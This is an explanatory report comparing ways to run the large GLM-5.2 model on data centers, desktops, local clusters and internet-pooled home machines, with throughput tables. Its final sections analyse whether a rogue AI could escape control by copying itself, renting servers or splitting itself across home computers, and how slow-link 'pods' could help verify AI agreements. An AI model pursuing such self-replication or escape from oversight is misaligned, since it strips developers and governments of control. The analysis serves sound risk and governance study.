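Someone can use GLM-5.2 without a pool of home computers by paying for a data-center service, buying one desktop with a lot of memory, or connecting a few machines in one room. Owners of home computers can also run a smaller model on each machine instead of GLM-5.2.

### The same model on different hardware

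In July 2026, LMSYS got more than 500 tokens per second for one user from eight B300 data-center chips. Commercial services are usually slower. Baseten, for example, advertises over 280 tokens per second, as measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

People have also run the model on single machines at home. *Benchmarks on M3 Ultra 512GB (oMLX v0.5.1)* describes a Mac Studio with enough memory for the whole 4-bit model. Most PCs have to keep the bulk of the weights in main memory, which is much slower than a graphics card's memory. On *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, Unsloth's download page for compressed versions of the model, the user SlavikF reports 4.21 tokens per second from one RTX 5090 gaming card and 384 GB of main memory. Another user of the Unsloth files got 2.97 tokens per second from two 96 GB workstation cards and 512 GB of main memory.

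| Hardware | Link between machines | Tokens per second, one user | Weights | Guessing | Test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 chips in one server | NVLink | over 500 | 4-bit | built-in module, 5 guesses | prompts of about 80,000 tokens |
| 6 cards with 96 GB, in several US states | internet | about 30 | 4-bit | separate draft model | not reported |
| 4 DGX Sparks | cables in one room | 27 | mix of 4-bit and 8-bit | built-in module, 4 guesses | 256-token tests |
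| 1 Mac Studio with 512 GB | none | 19–20 | 4-bit | built-in module | prose and code |
| The same Mac Studio | none | 15 | 4-bit | none | prose and code |
| 4 desktops similar to DGX Sparks, simpler software | cables in one room | 6.28 | 4-bit | none | short prompts |
| 1 RTX 5090 and 384 GB of main memory | none | 4.21 | 3-bit | none | 1,312-token prompt |
| 2 cards with 96 GB and 512 GB of main memory | none | 2.97 | 4-bit | none | 12,232-token prompt |
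| 6 cards with 96 GB, in several US states | internet | 1.87 | 4-bit | none | not reported |

Guessing distorts this comparison the most. According to LMSYS, GLM-5.2's built-in module often produced five or more tokens per pass, so the B300 chips made roughly 100 passes per second. The four DGX Sparks produced 27 tokens per second at about three tokens per pass, or about nine passes per second. The four similar desktops didn't use guessing, so their 6.28 passes per second produced 6.28 tokens per second. Most of the difference between the Sparks and the desktops therefore comes from guessing, although each of the Sparks' passes also did more work.

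The type of text also affects speed. In a reply to *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, a user with the same four-machine setup reports about 6.8 tokens per second on new text but 24 on structured text. The software guessed upcoming tokens by reusing sequences from earlier in the conversation, and nearly all its guesses were right. A short test with repetitive output could make almost any machine in the table look several times faster.

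These figures leave out the time spent reading the prompt, so prompt length affects them less than it otherwise would. LMSYS used long prompts, but about 92% of the prompt tokens were already cached. The Spark and desktop tests used short prompts, so they are a poor guide to performance in a long coding session.

Over the internet, leyten reached 30 tokens per second for a single user by keeping many guesses in progress at once. Delphi Digital's *Decentralized Inference* (2026), a report for investors, describes the project as impressive but calls for a third-party test with many simultaneous users. Data centers have their largest advantage when serving many users at once.

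### Hundreds of users at once

DaoCloud's 24 B300 chips served about 700 users at once with short prompts, at roughly 50 tokens per second per user. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, they could serve about 300, according to vLLM. Only eight of the chips generated answers. The other 16 processed prompts, so a long prompt from one user didn't interrupt another user's answer.

NVIDIA reports similar speeds for GLM-5.3 on older data-center chips. A typical user received 57 to 63 tokens per second when the system handled 24 to 128 requests at once.

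A home chain of 20 gaming cards with 20 Mb/s of upload can generate at most about 200 tokens per second across all its users.

The gap is even larger for prompt processing. One group of four B300 chips processed 8,000-token prompts at 47,806 tokens per second, over 200 times as fast as a home with 20 Mb/s of upload can send activations. A pool can hide some of its delay during decoding by guessing upcoming tokens, but guessing doesn't speed up prompt processing.

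### One desktop with a lot of memory

Mixture-of-experts models suit desktops with one good graphics card and plenty of main memory. The card holds the parts that every token uses, about 17 billion weights in GLM-5.2, and main memory holds the experts. For each token, the computer then reads about 23 billion expert weights from main memory, or 11.5 GB at 4 bits per weight.

An ordinary desktop processor that reads 50 GB per second needs 0.23 seconds for this, which limits it to about 4 tokens per second. Some workstation processors have eight memory channels instead of two and can read around 300 GB per second, which would cut the time to 0.038 seconds. Ordinary desktops also rarely have room for 400 GB of memory, so most people who run GLM-5.2 this way have a workstation or an old server.

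Cyrus' *GLM 5.2 local hardware requirements*, from a company that makes a coding agent, collects reports from users:

| Hardware | Weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX PRO 6000 cards and 1 TB of main memory | 4-bit | 13–15 |
| 2 RTX 5090 cards and 512 GB of main memory | 5-bit | about 12 |
| 4 RTX 3090 cards and 192 GB of main memory | 2-bit | about 7.3 |
| Server with 768 GB of main memory and no graphics card | 2-bit | 3–5.5 |

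Different people ran different tests, but their reports show how much the setup matters. The first machine was more than four times as fast as the one that generated 2.97 tokens per second, although both have the same type and number of cards and use the same 4-bit version of the model. The slower machine's owner complained of "very bad speeds", so a desktop running at 3 tokens per second probably has a problem that its owner could fix.

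Such a machine doesn't have to be expensive. In a Hacker News discussion with storus, segmondy describes running the 4-bit model at about 6 tokens per second on two RTX 3090 cards and 512 GB of older memory. The machine cost $2,400, but segmondy built it before hardware prices rose sharply.

Guessing tokens ahead can slow generation when the experts are in slow memory. When SlavikF turned on GLM-5.2's built-in guessing module, the speed fell from 4.2 to 1.4 tokens per second. Checking five tokens can require reading about three times as many weights as processing one. On the Mac Studio, which has much faster memory, the same module raised the speed by 24% on prose and 33% on code.

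Another way to fit the model on a desktop is to store the weights at even lower precision. Unsloth measured how well its compressed versions reproduce the original model's word choices. It describes the 4-bit and 5-bit versions as generally lossless, but accuracy was about 82% at 2 bits and 76% at 1 bit. A different word is often harmless, so this doesn't mean that 18% of the 2-bit model's answers are wrong. But over thousands of tokens of reasoning, a different choice has many chances to matter.

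A pool could also use the 2-bit version, which is about 245 GB. The pool would then need 12 gaming cards instead of 20, which would cut the network time per token from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds.

### When does a pool beat a desktop?

For a single user with a short prompt, a good desktop usually works better than a pooled model. The regional chain of 20 gaming cards generates 1.7 tokens per second without guessing and about 8 if 80% of guesses are right. Several of the desktops above are faster than that, and they don't depend on 20 people leaving their computers on.

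Long prompts change the comparison, because desktops that keep experts in main memory process prompts slowly. SlavikF's computer processed a prompt at 15 tokens per second, and the desktop with two workstation cards reached 77. A pool with 20 Mb/s of upload can pass on about 200 prompt tokens per second.

The next table applies the measured speeds to one step of a coding agent's work, with 6,400 new prompt tokens and a 400-token reply. The pool's figures are calculated assuming chunks of 128 tokens and a draft model whose guesses are right 80% of the time.

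| Setup | Reading 6,400 tokens | Writing 400 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 and 384 GB of main memory | 418 s | 95 s | 513 s |
| 2 workstation cards and 512 GB of main memory | 83 s | 135 s | 218 s |
| Regional pool of 20 gaming cards, calculated | 43 s | 50 s | 93 s |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB | 33 s | 20 s | 53 s |
| 4 DGX Sparks in one room | 13 s | 27 s | 40 s |
| DaoCloud's service, at its target speeds | 2.5 s | 8 s | 10.5 s |

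The Spark figures come from a setup in Cyrus's collection that processed prompts at 450 to 512 tokens per second and generated about 15 tokens per second. SlavikF's prompt was short, and SlavikF's computer might process a longer one faster because each read of the weights would be used for more tokens.

By this estimate, the pool would finish well before the two PCs but after the Mac. If every home had 100 Mb/s of upload bandwidth, the pool would process the prompt in about 9 seconds and roughly match the Mac's total time.

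The pool has a clearer advantage when many people use it. A desktop that reads experts from main memory gains little from serving several conversations at once, because each conversation needs different experts. A pool gains much more, but each person would still wait a long time for an answer.

Cost matters too, but mostly because the pool's members already own their computers. It wouldn't be worth buying 20 gaming PCs and putting them in 20 homes to run GLM-5.2. A pool makes sense for people who each have one gaming card, can't afford a machine with over 400 GB of memory, and need this particular model.

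### Machines connected by a cable

If the machines can be in the same room, a direct cable removes nearly all the delay and makes tensor parallelism worthwhile. The four DGX Sparks reached 27 tokens per second this way, according to *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark*. With four users, their total output rose to 52.5 tokens per second, or about 13 per user.

The four similar desktops used software that passes activations from machine to machine over an ordinary network protocol. Their combined speed was only 9 tokens per second with four users, and slightly lower with eight. One person modified the software so that each machine wrote directly into the others' memory. This made transfers 4% to 22% faster but didn't change the speed for a single conversation. Once machines are in one room, the speed depends mainly on their memory and software.

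Cyrus found DGX Sparks on sale for $4,699 each, or about $18,800 for four, and RTX PRO 6000 cards for $13,250 each. The six cards in leyten's internet test would cost $79,500 at that price, not including the computers they run in. They generated text only slightly faster than four Sparks, although each card's memory is several times as fast as a Spark's. People who have six such cards would do much better to put them in one building.

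Adding a second machine doesn't double the speed, even in the same room. One user in Cyrus's collection measured 18.8 tokens per second on one Mac Studio and 23.4 on two. The second machine is more useful when the model doesn't fit on the first. NVIDIA's pair of DGX Stations, joined by a direct cable, is a much more expensive example. Cyrus was quoted about $100,000 for one station.

### A smaller model on every machine

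If a whole model fits on one card, every layer's output is already where the next layer needs it. The machine also picks the new token itself and feeds it back in, so the next pass can start immediately.

Only text has to cross the internet. A 10,000-token prompt is about 40 KB of text, which takes 16 milliseconds to send at 20 Mb/s. In a GLM-5.2 chain, the same prompt produces 123 MB of activations that have to cross every boundary. A 40-millisecond delay makes the first word of the answer arrive slightly later, but the rest streams back as fast as the machine generates it, because the machine doesn't wait for a reply between tokens.

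Dropouts also do less damage when each machine runs its own small model. Suppose each machine has a 5% chance of leaving in a given hour. At 70 tokens per second, a small model writes 10,000 tokens in under two and a half minutes, and its machine has about a 0.2% chance of leaving in that time. If it does leave, another machine with the same model can continue from the text already written. The 20-machine chain, without guessing, has only a 19% chance of writing that much uninterrupted.

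A user still has to trust the machine's owner, but that is one person instead of 20. Darkbloom's *A new topology for private inference* describes a network of Macs designed to keep even a machine's owner from reading prompts. It encrypts requests, isolates the program's memory and blocks debugging tools. Delphi Digital considers these protections serious, though they depend on Apple's security.

### What existing networks do

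Block designed Mesh LLM to avoid splitting models where possible. If a model fits on one machine, the software runs it there, and other members of the mesh send their requests to that machine. Different machines can offer different models. If the last machine serving a model leaves the mesh, an idle one detects this within about a minute and can take over.

When a dense model has to be split, Mesh LLM picks the machines with the shortest delays and excludes any with a round-trip time above 80 milliseconds. Block reports reducing round trips per token from 558 to 8. At 40 milliseconds per round trip, 558 would add about 22 seconds to each token, and eight still add about a third of a second. Excluded machines can still send requests, because delay between a user and a complete model matters much less.

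Darkbloom runs every model whole on a single Mac. Its price list includes GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of weights. At 14 to 22 GB, they fit on many ordinary Macs. In July 2026, Darkbloom's *Installing and setting up the provider agent* also listed larger models, up to the 243 GB MiniMax M2.5, but only for Macs with at least 256 GB of memory. In November, its instructions still required each model to fit in one Mac's memory.

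These networks are small compared with a data center. Delphi Digital reports a peak of about 250 Macs on Darkbloom. It also describes Dolphin, which sends each request to a gaming PC or other machine that can serve the chosen model. The project reports sustaining about 9,400 tokens per second. DaoCloud's 24 chips could produce nearly four times as many tokens per second with a much larger model.

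Some companies split models across home computers. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reported in September 2026 that Far Labs was preparing to launch such a service. Far Labs claimed delays of 100 milliseconds or less, but both it and its competitor Evolving Edge were aiming at smaller open models, not the largest ones. The article also mentions Salad, an established network that lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards in use each day. Networks of home computers can therefore get large, even if very few of the computers could form a fast chain.

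### How good are the small models?

Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, uses about 3.8 billion weights per token, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.2. The table compares DaoCloud's test results for the 4-bit GLM-5.2 with the scores in *Gemma 4 26B A4B*, a page by AI/ML API, which sells access to Gemma.

| | GLM-5.2 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in total | 744 billion | 25.2 billion |
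| Weights active per token | about 40 billion | about 3.8 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 433 GB | 18 GB |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 92.9% | 82.3% |

The models score similarly on MMLU-Pro, but Gemma makes about two and a half times as many mistakes as the other model on GPQA. The two sets of tests may have used different settings, so small differences mean little.

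GLM-5.2 also solved 85.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software. AI/ML API lists a score of 77.1% for Gemma on LiveCodeBench, but that test consists of self-contained programming problems, so the two scores aren't comparable. Finding a bug in a large project takes many steps, which gives a weaker model more chances to go wrong.

Small models are fast enough. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that uses about 3 billion weights per token, on a single Mac. The model wrote 79 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of context and 48 with 64,000, and read prompts at 754 to 1,887 tokens per second. At the speeds measured with the longest context, one step of the coding agent's work would take about 13 seconds, compared with 93 for the pool running GLM-5.2. At 8 bits per weight,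 Qwen3-Coder-Next needs about 90 GB of memory, which is too much for a gaming card but fits comfortably on a Mac with 128 GB.

Some models between these small ones and GLM-5.2 in size fit on one unusually large home machine. Classmethod's *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* describes running a model with 320 billion weights on a single DGX Spark. At 2 bits per weight, the model generated 17.7 tokens per second for one user and about 27 in total for two. In the test, whether the model was practical to use depended largely on how much it reasoned. It reasons as much as possible by default, and users have to ask for less.

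### What can many small copies replace?

The regional pool takes 21 minutes to write one 10,000-token reasoning trace with GLM-5.2, assuming 8 tokens per second. If the same 20 machines each run a small model at 70 tokens per second, they can write about 175 traces of that length in the same time. The value of those 175 attempts compared with one attempt by GLM-5.2 depends mainly on whether anyone can tell which are right.

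Some answers are easy to check. A program can run a set of tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 175 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
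| 0% | 0% |

Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a large difference in skill if the small model sometimes succeeds, but not if it lacks a fact or idea that the problem requires. An average score doesn't show which of these applies. A model that solves 20% of problems might have a 20% chance on each one, or it might always solve the same fifth and never the rest. A few more attempts would help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second.

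The tests also have to be accurate. If 1% of attempts are right and the tests accept 1% of the wrong ones, about two right and two wrong answers would pass out of 175 attempts, and the software would have no way to choose between them. More attempts would add passing answers of both kinds at about the same rate.

When the software can't check answers, it can take a majority vote among several attempts. Gemma answers 82.3% of GPQA questions correctly. If it had the same chance on every question and each attempt were independent, a majority of three attempts would be right 92% of the time and a majority of five 96%, which is better than GLM-5.2's single attempt. But if Gemma always gets the same 82.3% of questions right, voting changes nothing. Real models are in between, because they make some mistakes at random, which voting removes, and repeat others because every copy learned the same thing.

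Voting can even make a result worse. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many attempts will almost certainly be wrong. Using different models helps if they make different mistakes. Mesh LLM has a feature for this, which queries two other models when a small model is uncertain and uses the first answer that comes back. Block doesn't report how often this improves the result, and the fastest answer isn't necessarily the best.

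Many copies are also useful when a job has separate parts. Twenty machines can summarize 20 documents or check 20 files for errors at the same time, without exchanging anything until they finish. Different kinds of models can also divide the work. GLM-5.2 can't read images, so the developer with four DGX Sparks uses a separate Mac to run a small vision model, which describes each image in words and passes the description to GLM-5.2. This works well for screenshots and documents but less well for fine visual detail, because GLM-5.2 never receives the image itself. The two models exchange only text, once per image, so they could be in different homes with hardly any loss of speed.

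Jobs are harder to share when each step depends on the one before, because extra machines can't start a step until the previous one is finished. Suppose a task has 20 such steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task correctly 82% of the time, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so only 36% of the time. The stronger model is hard to replace unless a reliable check exists for every step. With such checks, the weaker model can try again after a mistake, and allowing up to two independent attempts per step raises its success rate to 95%.

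Large and small models can also work together. segmondy finds GLM-5.2 at 6 tokens per second "great for planning", which requires good judgment but little text. A 1,000-token plan takes under three minutes at that speed, and faster models could then carry out its separate parts.

A pool of gaming cards can't easily run GLM-5.2 and small models at once, because each card's share of GLM-5.2 leaves no room for an 18 GB Gemma. The pool would have to alternate between them. If each machine keeps both sets of weights on a fast solid-state drive, switching takes perhaps 10 seconds, so the pool could run small models during the day and use GLM-5.2 overnight for jobs that need it.

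## Could an AI system run itself on pooled home machines?

Some researchers worry about AI systems that keep running against their developers' wishes. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that operates outside human control and in ways its developers or users didn't intend. Such a system would need computing power, and nobody can switch off millions of home computers at once the way an owner can switch off a data center.

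One reason for thinking that a rogue system would run short of computing power is that home machines can't stand in for a data center. The argument has three premises:

1. A capable model is too large for one home machine.
2. Home connections are too slow to split the model across several machines.
3. A system with only slow copies, or only a few copies, is less dangerous.

Published threat assessments seem to barely cover splitting one model across many homes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica" on other machines or clusters. Vermeer likewise considers replicated instances that coordinate over the internet. People have discussed split models online, but the useful measurements come from engineers looking for cheaper ways to run models.

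### Is a capable model too large for one home machine?

GLM-5.2 is far too large for a gaming card, but a rogue system might not need a model that size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports self-replication with open models, including one with 27 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Both run on a single A100 data-center chip and are small enough for a high-end gaming card.

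Using data up to August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models that fit on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real gap may be somewhat longer.

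If that pattern continues, a dangerous model's size would delay its spread to home machines by perhaps a year or two, and by then defenders would have stronger models too.

Some home machines can already hold very large models. The programmer antirez describes running a 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at home, for about 12,000 in total (presumably dollars or euros), and using it to write a C compiler. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) uses a local cluster of four desktops to run Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Machines like these are still rare in homes, and antirez sees almost no hope that NVIDIA hardware will get cheaper. Memory is also in short supply.

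### Are home connections too slow?

Before 2026, there was strong evidence that internet delay kept pooled machines from running a large model at a usable speed. Petals reached at most about six tokens per second. Then leyten's Shard project reached about 30 with GLM-5.2 on six workstation cards. Starlog, a site that reviews software, calls Shard a proof of concept, and the machines were probably not in homes. Even so, it's no longer safe to assume that internet delay rules out a usable speed for one conversation on a few large-memory machines.

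The premise remains strong for ordinary gaming cards. A chain of 20 cards in one region would generate only about 8 tokens per second even if 80% of its guessed tokens were correct, and slow uploads would delay the processing of long prompts.

It is stronger still for running many fast copies. Suppose the 60,000 consumer graphics cards in daily use on the Salad network all had 24 GB of memory, stayed on, and formed 3,000 regional chains running GLM-5.2. With conversations of 10,000 tokens, and leaving out the time to read prompts, they would compare with DaoCloud's data-center setup as follows:

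| | 60,000 gaming cards | About 75 B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once | 63,000 | 2,200 |
| Tokens per second for each | 1.7 | 50 |
| Total tokens per second | 110,000 | 110,000 |

Keeping more of the KV cache in main memory could raise the pools' total to their upload limit, equivalent to about 400 chips. A large AI data center has far more, with tens of thousands of chips or more. If each card instead ran its own small model at 70 tokens per second, the cards would produce about 4 million tokens per second in total.

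### Are slow or few copies less dangerous?

The answer depends on how the system would cause harm. *Scaling inference* discusses a scenario by Holden Karnofsky in which human-level AI systems defeat humanity through speed, coordination and numbers. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to create the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In the chains above, each conversation uses roughly one gaming card and runs at 1.7 tokens per second, so home pools would be a very poor way to run that many copies.

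Longer reasoning also reduces the number of copies of a model that the same chips can run, as Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If a model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, the chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, thinks a model that copied itself off its developer's servers would probably fall behind newer models. Keeping up would take many graphics chips and world-class skill in machine learning. The model might instead find work, possibly criminal, that paid its cloud bills. Leike thinks this wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic but could cause a lot of harm.

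A few slow copies can also get a lot done given enough time. At 1.7 tokens per second, one conversation produces about 147,000 tokens a day, enough for a typical task on Z.ai's coding benchmark even at GLM-5.2's highest effort setting. At 30 tokens per second, it produces about 2.6 million tokens a day. Speed matters most when the system has to react quickly or compete with faster systems, and much less when a task has no deadline.

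*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) emphasizes persistence over speed, arguing that shutting down servers will no longer be effective once AI systems can reliably copy themselves across the world's computers. A small number of copies may be less dangerous at first, but that is limited reassurance if nobody can stop them from multiplying.

### Would a rogue system need home machines at all?

The most direct reply to the scarcity argument is that a system with money could rent servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the price of two H100 chips, enough to run a model with 122 billion weights, at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, eight H100s would cost $20 to $32 an hour, or roughly $500 to $800 a day, and have enough memory for the 4-bit GLM-5.2. The chips in a rented server have fast links, so the speed of home connections wouldn't matter. However, the most capable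 models may need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware, according to the paper.

The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, assumes that rogue systems spend most of their income on more computing power. It puts their number at about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million by early 2027, though these figures are only one writer's forecast. The writer also expects model size to limit the population, because one of the scenario's models, roughly as capable as a human at many tasks, is too large for more than a few million copies.

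Renting also has weaknesses, because the provider can close an account and, in the scenario, governments require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Splitting the model across home machines would avoid dependence on a few providers but make the system dependent on many owners.

If each machine has a 5% chance of leaving in any hour, a 20-card chain without spare machines has practically no chance of staying complete for a day. Legitimate projects can ask or pay people to leave their computers on. An unauthorized system would also need thousands of owners to keep cooperating, and any of them could withdraw or report it.

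Sending a guess every 13 milliseconds would also create heavy traffic, with each home uploading about 82 GB a day for one conversation. A fully used 20 Mb/s connection uploads 216 GB a day, which leaves the household no upload capacity for anything else.

A split model would also be unusually vulnerable to network disruption because it needs the network for every token. If rerouted traffic raised the delay per transfer from 25 to 100 milliseconds, the regional chain would slow from 1.7 to 0.5 tokens per second without guessing. Vermeer examines a global internet shutdown as a last resort against a rogue AI and finds that it would be extremely difficult, greatly damage society, and probably be incomplete. Whole copies could keep running on their own machines during a shutdown, though they would struggle to coordinate or spread.

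These problems make a pool of home machines unattractive to a rogue system. Rented servers can run a large model much faster, and a small model can run on one home machine. The scarcity argument is therefore fairly convincing about large models split across homes, but it doesn't show that a rogue system would lack computing power.

### Could slow links help enforce an agreement?

The same differences in data size could help governments check that a data center isn't training a large model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose grouping chips into "pods". Chips within a pod would have fast links to each other, but the pod would have a very slow connection to anything outside it. Inspectors could check the equipment in person and with cameras, without seeing the model or its code. The proposal builds on work by Kulp and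 colleagues on manufacturing chips in fixed sets, but governments could also apply it to chips already in use.

Running a model requires much less outside communication than training one across several pods. A pod that holds a whole model only has to receive and send text. In ordinary distributed training, each pod also has to share its gradients, the adjustments to the weights that it calculates from its part of the training data. There is about one gradient for every weight.

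Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100 chips. Each pod must send and receive about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. They also consider a method that needs less bandwidth, in which pods communicate a hundredth as often and compress the gradients to a hundredth of their size. They suggest a limit of 1 Mb/s in each direction, or 125 KB per second.

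| Use of the connection | Data per second | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text for running the model | 85 KB | 0.7 |
| Economical distributed training | 13.1 MB | 105 |
| Ordinary distributed training | 131 GB | about 1 million |

The limit therefore leaves enough bandwidth for text but would make even training designed to use little bandwidth about 100 times slower. This slowdown is a rough estimate, because Scher and Thiergart multiplied savings from separate experiments, some on small models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes a combination of methods that cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100. Ordinary training with that saving would still need about 10,000 times the proposed limit, but further progress could narrow the gap.

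Training with a pipeline needs less bandwidth because pods exchange activations instead of gradients. With 5,000 numbers per activation, a 1 Mb/s link carries only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression increased that rate 100 times, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

Smaller pods could also restrict the use of large models. Scher and Thiergart give the example of pods with only four chips. Four 80 GB H100s couldn't hold the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, so two pods would have to share it. A 1 Mb/s link between them could carry about 10 activations per second, so the activations for a 100,000-token prompt would take 2.7 hours to send. This would stop a commercial service, but one user could still get up to 10 tokens per second, or nearly 40 if the pods compressed activations to 4 bits.

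A limit on the number of chips would also need regular updates. The 2-bit GLM-5.2 would fit on four H100s, and four of the 252 GB chips in NVIDIA's DGX Stations would have more than twice the memory needed for the 4-bit version. A limit on total memory would need updating less often, though better compression would weaken it too.

The slow connection causes practical problems even for permitted uses. Loading Llama 3.1 405B through it would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally allowing a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video might not fit within the limit. The limit also wouldn't prevent developers from using the pods to generate text as training data. Scher and Thiergart still rate the proposal as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under two years.

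Inspectors would need access to the buildings, so the proposal would suit data centers much better than homes. A home with 20 Mb/s of upload has 20 times the proposed bandwidth, and checking millions of homes would be impractical. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips as well as buildings, partly because distributed training could let many smaller sites work together.
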